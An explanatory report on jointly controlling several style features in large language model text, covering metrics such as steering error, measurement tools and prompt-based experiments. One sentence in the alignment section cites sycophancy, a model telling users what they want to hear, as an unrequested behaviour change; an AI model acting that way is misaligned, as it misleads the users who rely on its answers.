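# Controlling several features of style at once in text from large language models

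## What it means to control several features of style at once

A large language model is a program that continues text, and assistants built on these models write and rewrite text on request. Users often care about how the text reads as well as what it covers. A *style dimension* is a property of text that can vary by degree, such as length, formality, reading difficulty or humour. Joint control of style means setting several of these dimensions in the same text, each to the degree the user wants.

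Suppose someone pastes in a chatty account of last night's events and asks for a version that is shorter, more formal and easier to read. Each request is ordinary, but the combination is unusual in written English, where formal prose tends to be longer and to use longer words. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues note in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) that people often ask for text to be more formal and longer, but seldom more formal and shorter.

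They also give an example that combines two of the three requests, "more formal" and "easier to read". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question", who is "an acquaintance from high school". Pronouns fell from 20.9% of the words to 8.7% and nouns rose from 8.8% to 22.0%, which counts as more formal on the researchers' measure. But the text became much harder to read. Sentences stayed about 22 words long while the average word grew from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which alone added about seven school grades under a standard readability formula. The researchers then trained the same model further on requests to change either formality or reading difficulty, but never both. When asked for both, the retrained model still lengthened the words, to an average of 1.4 syllables, but it cut the sentences to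 12.5 words, and the text became both more formal and easier to read. The researchers chose this example because the training helped so much, so it doesn't show the typical gain. The difficulty of combining the requests is general, though. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, missed its targets by more when a request moved formality and reading difficulty in opposite directions (a median error of 0.535) than when it moved them in the same direction (0.404).

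Combining controls can cause two problems. The first is spillover, as in the example, where making the text more formal also made it harder to read. If the user had not mentioned reading difficulty, this change would count as a *side effect*. *Entanglement* is a model's general tendency to change two dimensions together, even though a writer could vary them separately. Spillover alone would be manageable. If asking for more formal text always raised reading difficulty by the same amount, the user could ask for that much extra simplification, tune each control separately and add the adjustments together.

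The other problem is interference, where adding a second control changes how the first one works, so that arithmetic no longer holds. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models to continue stories at five levels of humour and checked whether the results came out in the intended order. For an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the rank correlation was 0.81 with humour alone and 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. For Qwen3-14B it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), on the role of prompting in text generation, reports more loosely that prompts handle single dimensions well but that joint requests tend to favour one dimension over another.

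A method for controlling several features of style at once needs two properties, which *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls *specificity* and *composability*. Specificity means that a change leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and composability means that several changes combine without harmful interaction. Three separately tuned controls can be used together only if the method has both properties.

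### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far it computes a series of *activations*, vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. From the last of these it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_t(v) = \frac{\exp(s_t(v))}{\sum_{u}\exp(s_t(u))}$$

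Here $s_t(v)$ is the score of token $v$ at step $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

This matters for style because a word count or a reading grade is a property of the finished passage, and no step in the loop sets it directly. Any control has to act through hundreds of small choices.

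After its first round of training, a model only continues text in the style of the internet. Two later stages turn it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes them by whether they work on single tokens or whole responses. *Instruction tuning* shows the model questions with good answers and trains it to predict each next token of the answer. *Reinforcement learning* has the model write whole responses, scores each one, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. When the score represents human preferences, it usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

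A style score exists only for a whole text, which suits reinforcement learning because the gap between the requested and measured style can serve as a negative reward. Instruction tuning needs example texts that already have the desired properties. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, also gives the model a default style before any user asks for one. Lambert contrasts a blunt reply to someone panicking about a presentation with a warm one, and credits this kind of training with the warmth. It also tends to make answers longer, because the people who compare answers often prefer the longer one, so a request for brevity goes against the model's training.

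Control can enter this process at four places:

- **The prompt.** An instruction changes the text the model starts from and leaves the model itself untouched.
- **The weights.** Further training changes the stored numbers that determine how the model responds to any input.
- **The word probabilities.** A program can raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens just before the softmax step.
- **The activations.** A program can add a *steering vector*, a direction associated with some property of the output, to the activations while the model is generating.

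### The problem stated formally

Let $y$ be the text a model produces. For each style dimension $i$ there is a *measuring function* $g_i$, which may be a rule, a classifier or another language model acting as judge, and which turns the text into a number. With $n$ dimensions the text gets a list of $n$ numbers,

$$g(y) = (g_1(y), \dots, g_n(y)).$$

The user's wishes form a second list of the same length, the *target vector* $z^*$. Joint control succeeds to the extent that the *steering error*, the distance between $g(y)$ and $z^*$, is small.

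Rewriting also has a starting point $z_0$, the measured values of the source text. Chang and colleagues place all three in one space, with every dimension rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They set the target for any dimension the user leaves out to the source's value, so that feature should stay the same. The invented figures below show the request from the opening, with variety of vocabulary as a fourth dimension the user didn't mention.

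| Dimension | Source | Target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Formality | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The output meets the length and formality targets exactly, but its reading difficulty moves in the wrong direction and its vocabulary changes when it wasn't supposed to. A check of only length and formality would miss both problems.

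Users rarely give numbers. They write "slightly more formal", and the model has to turn that into an amount, so part of a miss may come from the wording. Part may also come from the measuring function, which is why Chang and colleagues chose fixed rules such as word counts over learned judges for their first study. The formula also assumes that some text can meet the target at all. No text can have more distinct words than total words, for instance, and other conflicts are less obvious.

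### Three tasks with similar names

Papers on "multi-objective" or "multi-attribute" control work on at least three tasks, and a good result on one says little about the others.

*Hitting stated values* is the problem as just defined. In *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Chen and Zhou (2024) attach tags to an instruction to specify feature values, such as a word count of 6 and a noun count of 1. They then measure the absolute gap between the requested and actual value of each feature, so one word too many counts the same as one too few.

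*Moving a text in a stated direction* is less demanding. In *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, Leino and Karlgren show a judge model two answers, one with the intervention and one without. The judge picks the answer that better fits the intended style or declares a tie. Any noticeable shift in the right direction counts, whatever its size. The test by Labroo and colleagues falls between these two tasks. Their prompts name a level from 0 to 4, but a rank correlation checks only the order of the outputs, so a model could score perfectly even if its funniest text were barely funnier than its driest.

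In *maximising several rewards* there is no target value. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give each response one reward per objective, $r_1$ to $r_M$. The user supplies *preference weights* $w_1$ to $w_M$, which are at least zero and sum to one, and training pushes up the weighted sum

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_M r_M.$$

A prompt in their system might ask for a reply that is 80% harmless and 20% helpful. These percentages set how much weight each reward gets, point for point, not how harmless or helpful the text should be.

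The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable outcomes from which no change improves one objective without worsening another. It applies when the task is to maximise rewards, because it assumes that more of each objective is always better.

For most style dimensions that presupposition fails. A text of 120 words is not better than one of 130 unless someone asked for 120. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless introduce their work as reaching target values "on the Pareto frontier", although their features include the number of nouns, where neither more nor fewer is an improvement. (One could treat the size of each miss as something to minimise and draw a front through those, but that would be a front of errors and not of styles.)

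Suppose a user wants a 400-word text cut to 120 words and gets 300. The output is shorter, but still 180 words over the target. It could still be a good trade-off, depending on how much a shorter text would have lowered the other rewards and how the rewards are weighted.

Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Lee and colleagues use "steering" to mean giving a model a stated preference, and say in a footnote that they do not mean intervening on activations, which is how Ostermann and colleagues use the word. Nguyen and colleagues use "control vector" for the list of target values, while Leino and Karlgren use it for a direction added to the activations. In this report, the list is always called a target vector and the direction a steering vector.

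### Who needs joint control, and why it bears on alignment

A teacher, for example, may need a 300-word passage on marine ecosystems that suits a particular grade. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash, generating 38 passages with each model. Their system adjusted the requested length to correct a known bias and tried again if the length was wrong. Average length came within 7 to 12% of the request, but only 21 to 32% of the passages fell within the requested range of reading difficulty. The researchers note that the two constraints interact because simplifying a passage changes its length.

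Accessibility creates a similar need. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of matching a text to readers with different levels of literacy. A reader with low literacy may find a simplified text no easier to get through if it is twice as long as the original.

Requests to personal assistants are smaller and more varied. A user may want an email to be slightly funnier but still persuasive, or want a plain yes or no where another user wants the full explanation. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) replaces such instructions with sliders, and shows an invitation to a campus event at four settings of enthusiasm. The printed excerpt has 37 words at the lowest setting and 51 at the highest. In this single example, the enthusiasm slider evidently changed length as well, so a user with a word limit would have to correct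 for that.

Style control matters to *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because style gives a checkable test of whether a model did what someone asked and nothing else. Counting words takes no judgement, and a fixed formula gives the same text the same reading grade every time. For most instructions that matter, people can dispute whether the model complied and whether it did anything extra, because it takes judgement to decide whether an answer was honest or flattered the user. Chang and colleagues argue that a single overall score can hide unrequested changes in behaviour, including harmful ones such as *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Measuring several dimensions at once makes some of those changes visible.

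Passing the test is weak evidence that a model behaves well in other ways, since a model could hit every length and formality target and still mislead its users. Failing seems more informative. If a model cannot shorten a paragraph without changing its vocabulary, there is little reason to assume that it leaves subtler things alone. The test also has to count both whether the model makes the requested changes and whether it preserves the other features. In a simpler version of their experiment, with one requested change at a time, Chang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B returned the source text word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases, which avoided side effects but did not make the requested change.

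## Measuring style and scoring a miss in several dimensions

Steering error is calculated from measurements of style, which researchers make with counting rules, trained classifiers or LLM judges. A faulty measure can count a good text as a miss or a miss as a success, and the final score doesn't distinguish these errors from the model's. Researchers also need a formula to combine misses on several features into one score, and some of the formulas in use rank the same systems in opposite orders.

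### Counting rules

A counting rule computes a feature from the words of the text. *LFTK* (Lee and Lee, 2023) presents an open-source toolkit of more than 220 such features, from plain word counts to readability formulas. Nguyen and colleagues took the 14 features they control from that toolkit.

Chang and colleagues also rely on rules. They score formality by adding up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracting those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, and shifting the result onto a scale from 0 to 100. For variety of vocabulary, a program moves through the text, tracking the ratio of distinct words to all words. Whenever the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program ends the current chunk and starts a new one. The score is the average chunk length.

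Anyone can check this arithmetic, but a rule registers only what it counts. The Flesch reading-ease formula, one of the 14 features that Nguyen and colleagues use, depends on sentence length and word length alone:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. "The brown fox jumped quickly." has one sentence, five words and six syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 5.075 − 101.52, or about 100.2. Scrambling the words does not change the score.

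Nguyen and colleagues use this sentence to show how they format their data, and their tags list six words and a reading ease of 102.05. That score matches a count of six words and seven syllables, which gives 206.835 − 6.09 − 98.7 = 102.045. The sixth word is almost certainly the full stop, because their word count is the number of tokens found by spaCy, the language-processing library on which LFTK runs, and spaCy treats a full stop as a separate token. The seventh syllable may also come from the full stop, or the tool may have counted "jumped" as two syllables.

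Another example from the same paper fits this explanation. The researchers asked their model to define inflation in 54 words and measured 56 in the answer. A count by hand gives 52 words, three full stops and a comma, which total 56. By the hand count, the answer was two words too short, but the tool recorded it as two words too long.

A consistent quirk like this does little harm to a model trained on the tool's own counts, because the model can learn what the tool counts as a word. The comparison is less fair to models without that training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, was told only that the tag gives the total number of words, not that the total includes commas.

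Irregular errors are harder to learn. LFTK sometimes returned a reading ease above 121.22, the highest score the formula allows, which is the score of a one-word sentence with one syllable. A higher score requires fewer syllables than words, so the tool must have counted some tokens as words with no syllables. Nguyen and colleagues removed examples with impossible values, but this filter misses wrong values that are possible, and they list the resulting noise in their training tags as a limitation.

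For the sentence "I love research but my professor is strange." in the toolkit's documentation, Lee and Lee list eight total words but nine unique words, which is impossible if both counts follow the same rule. Presumably only the unique count includes the full stop, since the toolkit has a setting for punctuation.

Syllable counts are another weak point, because English spelling doesn't determine them. Bowers warns that *Lingua::EN::Syllable*, a small syllable-counting program unrelated to LFTK, is off by one for about 10 to 15% of dictionary words. One extra syllable lowers the reading ease of the fox sentence by 16.9 points but that of a 500-word text by only 0.17, so the formula is far more reliable on long passages. The vocabulary measure also isn't considered valid for texts under 50 words, so Chang and colleagues left out source texts shorter than that.

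Some counts also depend on a trained model. Both research groups use spaCy's statistical tagger to identify the nouns they count, so any tagging mistakes affect the formality score.

### Classifiers

No one has a rule for measuring humour or persuasiveness by counting features of a text. One alternative is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Labroo and colleagues note that the labels are often subjective and that classifiers often do badly on text unlike their training examples.

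Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, show how large the second problem can be. They tested three topic classifiers on a standard collection of news articles, and all three were right 94 or 95% of the time. They then applied the classifiers to text from PPLM, a 2019 method that shifts the word choices of the small model GPT-2 toward a wanted topic. The classifiers disagreed much more on this text, finding the intended topic in 65.9%, 68.6% and 81.9% of the texts.

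Such gaps can change which system appears better. On control of positive or negative sentiment, two of three classifiers scored the system GeDi above another system, Prior CTG (95.0% to 92.8%, and 97.6% to 92.8%). The third scored GeDi lower, at 81.0% to Prior CTG's 92.3%.

When the goal is to control the degree of formality, a classifier's probability may not be a suitable measure. It estimates how likely a text is to be formal, and a mildly formal text can be as easy to classify as a very formal one. Using the probability as a formality level therefore requires a separate check that it rises with the degree of formality.

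### LLM judges

An LLM judge can score style from a plain-language question, without labelled examples. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), which steers several traits through a model's activations, used GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer from 0 to 10 on every target trait. A rating of 7 has no fixed meaning outside that judge and prompt. As a check, the researchers had a second judge rescore all the answers from one model on one dataset.

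Comparing two texts avoids the need for a fixed scale, but the order of presentation can sway the judge. When Labroo and colleagues had a judge rank all five versions of a text at once, it placed whichever version came first at the bottom far too often. They switched to pairs and showed each pair in both orders. The judge's verdict counts as 1 when it finds more of the quality in the text shown first, 0 when it finds more in the other and 0.5 for a tie. If $a$ is the verdict with text $i$ shown first and $b$ the verdict with text $j$ shown first, the score for text $i$ against text $j$ is

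$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

If a judge always picks the first text, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the score is 0.5, a tie. Position bias of this kind makes the comparison uninformative but favours neither text. The researchers also compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with human participants and found that the two agreed fairly well.

Counting rules and model judges don't always agree. Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a source text or its rewrite was higher on each of their four dimensions. Its answers matched the counting rules 84.1% of the time for length, 73.3% for formality, 73.2% for reading difficulty and 67.0% for variety of vocabulary, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement on length may have been lower than expected because the prompt asked which version was "more verbose", and a short text can be wordy. For the other dimensions, it is unclear whether the judge or the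 rules were wrong. A small model makes mistakes as a judge, and the part-of-speech formula may not capture what people mean by formality.

### Steering error and its two parts

Length is measured in words and reading difficulty in school grades, so misses on the two must be put on a common scale before they can be combined into one distance. Chang and colleagues measured 8,303 texts, took the range covering the middle 95% on each dimension, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, clipping values outside it. The range is 78 to 1,509 words for length, grade 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty, and 40.4 to 69.1 points for formality.

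A miss of 0.1 therefore equals 143 words, one school grade or 2.9 points of formality. These equivalences come from the sample of news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, not from evidence about what readers mind. A different sample would produce different steering errors for the same outputs.

Write $\hat z = g(y)$ for the measured output, with $z_0$ for the source and $z^*$ for the target as before. The steering error is the ordinary straight-line distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$. To find out what kind of miss it was, Chang and colleagues split the gap $z^* - \hat z$ into a part that lies along the line from source to target and a part at right angles to it. The first part gives miscalibration, as a fraction of the distance the user asked for:

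$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert (z^* - \hat z)\cdot(z^* - z_0)\rvert}{\lVert z^* - z_0\rVert^2}$$

The part at right angles, written with the sign $\perp$, gives orthogonality, as a fraction of the distance the text actually moved:

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0\rVert}$$

Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for reading difficulty. The user wants formality at 0.7 and says nothing about difficulty, so the target is (0.7, 0.5). The model produces a text that scores (0.6, 0.7).

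- The gap is 0.1 in formality and −0.2 in difficulty, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.04}$, or about 0.22.
- The user asked for a move of 0.3 and the output stopped 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33.
- The text moved 0.2 in each dimension, a total distance of about 0.28, and 0.2 of that was at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is about 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement. Here the text moved equally in both dimensions, so the angle is 45 degrees and the orthogonality is 0.71, which doesn't mean that 71% of the movement was unwanted. Orthogonality also doesn't depend on how far the text moved. An output at (0.4, 0.51) has barely changed, yet its orthogonality is 1, the maximum, because all of its movement was in the wrong dimension.

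When a user asks for two changes, orthogonality can be high even without side effects. Suppose the request is to raise formality by 0.3 and lower reading difficulty by 0.3, and the model only raises formality. No unrequested dimension has changed, but orthogonality is again 0.71 because the text moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction. A high value on a joint request may therefore mean that the model changed something else, or that it made one requested change but not the other. The separate values for each dimension show which happened.

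Neither miscalibration nor orthogonality is safe to use alone. A model that copies its source word for word has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1. When Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reduce only orthogonality, miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46, so the outputs were further from the target along the requested direction than the source texts were. Training to reduce only miscalibration raised orthogonality from 0.15 to 0.37.

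The published figures are also coarser than the formulas suggest, because the researchers sort both targets and outputs into bands before scoring them. The bands match the wording of the prompts, which use "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. This avoids penalising a model for failing to guess that "slightly" meant 0.13.

### Other scores for misses and gains

Nguyen and colleagues rescaled their absolute error for each feature so they could show all 14 on one chart. Zero is the smallest error that any of the compared systems made on that feature, and 1 is the 95th percentile of all their errors. The score therefore depends on which systems are compared. If the smallest error is 0 words and the 95th percentile is 40, a miss of 10 words scores 0.25. If adding a much worse system raises the 95th percentile to 100, the same miss scores 0.10. Two papers may therefore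 report the same "normalised error" of 0.25 for very different misses. For a reinforcement-learning baseline, the researchers instead divided the error by the feature's range in the training data, which doesn't change when systems are added.

Once the features are on a common scale, squaring the misses penalises one large miss more than several smaller ones that add up to the same amount. Missing one of two features by 0.4 and hitting the other exactly gives a total absolute error of 0.4, as does missing both by 0.2, but the sums of squares are 0.16 and 0.08. Chang and colleagues minimise squared error in their reinforcement learning. They scale each feature by its range, while Nguyen and colleagues use its standard deviation when they generate test targets of similar difficulty across features.

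The rank correlation used by Labroo and colleagues starts from the pairwise scores described above. They add up each text's scores against the other four, rank the five texts by the totals and compare that ranking with the requested order. Without ties, the correlation for one set of five is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{120},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a text's requested and judged rank. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.9, and swapping the lowest with the highest lowers it to −0.6. An average of 0.9 over many stories is harder to read. It could come from one small slip in every story, or from perfect order in 19 stories out of 20 and complete reversal in the last.

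*Geometric gain*, introduced by Ghasemi and colleagues, has no target value and measures improvement on several traits at once. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in the judge's rating for trait $k$ after steering. The size of the gain is the geometric mean of the changes, ignoring their signs,

$$M = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln(\lvert\Delta_k\rvert + \epsilon)\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of traits and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The score is $+M$ if every trait improved and $−M$ otherwise. They also report the fraction of traits that improved. The invented results below show how these measures differ from a plain average.

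| Method | Humour | Empathy | Average change | Geometric gain | Fraction improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −1 | +1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

By the average, A is the best method, although it made the text less empathetic when the user wanted more empathy. Geometric gain ranks B first, as its designers intended, but it also ranks C, which made both traits worse, above A. Once any trait has failed to improve, a larger gain on another trait makes the score more negative. Positive scores are informative, but a negative score reliably shows only that at least one trait failed to improve. The fraction improved ranks the three methods sensibly, though it would count a gain of 0.1 the same as a gain of 4.

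Averages cause the same problem when each attribute is scored as right or wrong. Lorandi and Belz asked systems for text with one of two sentiments and one of four topics. One system, Multi CTG, did about as well as guessing. It got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, the topic in 24.9%, and both in 12.5%, which is the rate expected from guessing among the eight combinations. The average of its sentiment and topic scores was 37.5%, which could be mistaken for weak but real control.

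Two methods with similar averages can also have opposite weaknesses. Prior CTG averaged 75.2% and PPLM 73.2%, but Prior CTG was much better at sentiment (85.5% against 59.7%) and PPLM at topic (86.6% against 64.9%). Prior CTG got both right in 53.9% of texts and PPLM in 51.9%, so nearly half the texts from each method missed at least one.

None of these formulas measures whether the text makes sense or keeps its meaning, so a model could meet every target with a passage about something else. Chang and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge to flag rewrites that no longer matched their source, and a person made the final decision. They rejected at most six of 2,048 responses in their main tests.

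*Perplexity*, the usual fluency score, is high when a reference language model assigns the text a low probability, so it penalises unusual words even in good sentences. On the sentiment-and-topic task, Lorandi and Belz measured a perplexity of about 12,300 for the 2023 model Falcon 40B and 36 for PPLM. An alternative, SLOR, subtracts the log-probability of the individual words from that of the sentence, then divides by sentence length. The two systems' SLOR scores were close, at 11.2 for Falcon and 12.7 for PPLM.

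### Published scores under a common protocol

When each research group chooses its own classifier and test prompts, a difference between two published scores may come from those choices rather than the systems. Lorandi and Belz tested how much this matters by rerunning 12 systems under the same conditions. In September 2023 they searched the main archive of computational-linguistics papers and found 44 with methods for controlling sentiment, topic or required keywords. Only 10 had both code and trained models available. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the rest, then added two general-purpose language models and two widely used older methods.

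Every system ran on the same prompts from four datasets, with three random seeds and the settings its developers recommended. For sentiment and topic, the score is the percentage of texts that a classifier judges to have the intended property, averaged over three classifiers. Six systems had a published result on one of these datasets, which allowed eight direct comparisons.

| System | Controlled property | Published score (%) | Score in the rerun (%) |
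|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. The correlation between published and new scores was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

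One system accounts for much of that weak correlation. DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities using one model trained on wanted text and another trained on unwanted text, dropped from 95.4% to 50.5%. Recalculating from the other seven pairs gives a correlation of about 0.74. All three classifiers scored DExperts at about 50% across the four datasets, the level of guessing, so classifier disagreement can't explain the drop. More likely, its sentiment control had no effect in the rerun, either because the method doesn't work on these prompts or because something went wrong in the setup. The researchers ran each system's code as a black box, so their results don't distinguish between the two.

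The systems are also old, mostly built on GPT-2, and none of the tests involved length, formality or reading difficulty. The rerun is therefore better evidence about how researchers score these systems than about current models. Even leaving DExperts aside, BOLT lost 15 points and CAT-PAW gained 27 on topic, so a ten-point lead is weak grounds for preferring a method if someone else tested the competitor with a different classifier.

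## Asking for several features in the prompt

The simplest way to control several features of style is to name them all in the prompt. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals, so it works even with commercial assistants that accept only text. To measure how much asking for two features at once weakens control over each, researchers need to compare it with asking for one, using the same model, task and scoring rule.

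### Adding a second feature

Labroo and colleagues made that comparison in January 2026. They grouped six features into three pairs that earlier research treats as distinct: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. The models argued for a claim, continued a short story, or turned a few fields of structured data into a description, with 75 items for each task. The prompts gave each feature a level from 0 to 4 and explained only that 0 means the feature is absent and 4 means it is maximally present.

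For each item, the model wrote five texts, one at each level of the feature under test. In one condition, the prompt mentioned only that feature. In the second, it also set the partner feature, at the same level for all five texts. In the third, it set the partner feature at a new random level for each text. The score is the average rank correlation between the requested order and the judge's ordering.

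The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the correlation for the feature alone, then with its partner at a fixed level, then with its partner at random levels.

| Feature (partner), task | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness), structured data | 0.73 / 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Persuasiveness (humour), structured data | 0.89 / 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.90 / 0.83 |
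| Formality (assertiveness), arguments | 0.92 / 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Politeness (clarity), stories | 0.84 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.92 |
| Clarity (politeness), stories | 0.45 / −0.01 / −0.07 | 0.92 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.74 / 0.64 |
| Clarity (politeness), arguments | −0.02 / 0.02 / −0.05 | 0.52 / 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.63 |

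Llama (2024) lost far more than Qwen (2025). Qwen's losses on humour were so small that four of the six statistical tests could not distinguish them from zero. Its losses on persuasiveness were larger, and the drop from 0.99 to 0.83 on structured data is far too consistent to be chance.

The two joint conditions help to separate interference from spillover. When the other feature is held at a fixed level, any constant spillover shifts all five texts equally and cannot change their order. Llama's fall from 0.73 to 0.31 on humour therefore looks like interference, with the model following the humour levels less closely once the prompt mentions persuasiveness. When the other feature's level varies, spillover can also reorder the texts, which may explain the further fall to 0.17.

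Llama's control of one feature was worst when the prompt asked for none of the second. On all three tasks, it controlled humour worst when the prompt set persuasiveness to 0, and formality worst when the prompt set assertiveness to 0. This effect is easy to understand for some pairs of features. Gemma's correlation for politeness on structured data was 0.42 when the prompt asked for no clarity and 0.94 when it asked for maximal clarity, and it is hard to grade the politeness of a text that makes no sense. Llama's humour result has no such explanation, and Gemma showed the opposite pattern for humour in stories.

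In one published example of this loss, Llama wrote a sober paragraph when asked for an argument about online privacy with no humour. When the prompt still asked for no humour but also set persuasiveness to 3, Llama compared modern life to the television show "Big Brother", "minus the cool prize money".

Clarity was often poorly controlled even when it was the only feature requested. Randomly ordering five texts would give an average rank correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Llama's rank correlations for clarity on arguments averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the requested levels had no detectable effect on the order. Adding politeness did not reduce control there only because there was none to begin with. Models may write clearly by default and interpret a request for "clarity 1 out of 4" poorly, or the judge may be unable to rank clarity.

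The human check of the judge doesn't settle this. Three people each saw six of the judge's rankings, one per feature, and said whether they agreed. Counting partial agreement as half a point, their agreement totaled 14 out of 18. They saw the judge's answer before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. All the rankings also came from prompts with a single feature.

The researchers also tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In stories, Phi-3.8B had little control of any feature except formality, even when asked for only one, and its humour score fell from 0.17 alone to 0.02 with persuasiveness fixed. Gemma-4B started with more control, and its humour score fell from 0.57 to 0.29. However, Gemma-4B kept almost all its control of persuasiveness on structured data (0.95 to 0.94), and Llama-3B followed formality levels better with a second feature than without one (0.59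 to 0.72). In these experiments, adding a second feature usually reduced control, but the size of the loss depended on the model, the task and the pair of features.

Even when the rank correlation is perfect, the style may have changed only slightly. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, from April 2026, measures the size of the change on Qwen3-8B. The prompts gave each style feature a setting such as "formality: 2/7", and GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of each feature on the same scale from 1 to 7. On average, the rating rose by 0.32 for each step in the setting, where perfect control would give 1. Moving a setting from 1 to 7 would therefore raise the rating by about two points instead of six. Part of the shortfall may arise because GPT-5-mini rarely gives ratings near the ends of the scale, but a method that altered the word probabilities reached 0.61 with the same judge.

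Coarser goals were easier to meet. In the same project, 12 people used ordinary prompts to reproduce target texts that differed in audience, tone and format. A rater only had to decide whether a text was formal, for instance, not how formal it was. With as many drafts as they could make in 15 minutes, the participants met an average of 3.31 of the four preferences in each target.

### Three changes to an existing text

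When a model rewrites a text, it also has to leave some features of the source unchanged. Chang and colleagues, who first posted their results in May 2025, gave models 64 source texts with 32 targets for each, a total of 2,048 requests. Each target changed three of their four dimensions (length, formality, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary) by 0.1 to 0.7 on the rescaled range and kept the fourth at its original value. A typical request was for a version that was longer, more formal and less diverse in its language. They generated the targets at random instead of taking them from real chats, so that unusual combinations would count as much as common ones.

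The models were OpenAI's GPT series from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3 to 3.3, two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and three sizes of Qwen3. The researchers also ran o1-mini and o3-mini but reported their results separately, because many of their answers were refusals or broke off early.

Llama-3.3-70B, released in December 2024, had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing a random level for each dimension gave 0.770, which is easy to beat. A rough calculation from the rules for generating targets suggests that returning every text unchanged would score about 0.7. On that estimate, the model's rewrites were only about a third closer to the target than the original texts. If the error of 0.452 were spread evenly over the four dimensions, a rewrite would miss by about 320 words, 2.3 school grades and 6.5 points of formality, with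 a similar miss on vocabulary.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. The direction of the change improved much less. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality in its family, at 0.718, so the text moved at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Some of that angle probably comes from uneven progress on the three requested changes rather than from a change to the fourth dimension.

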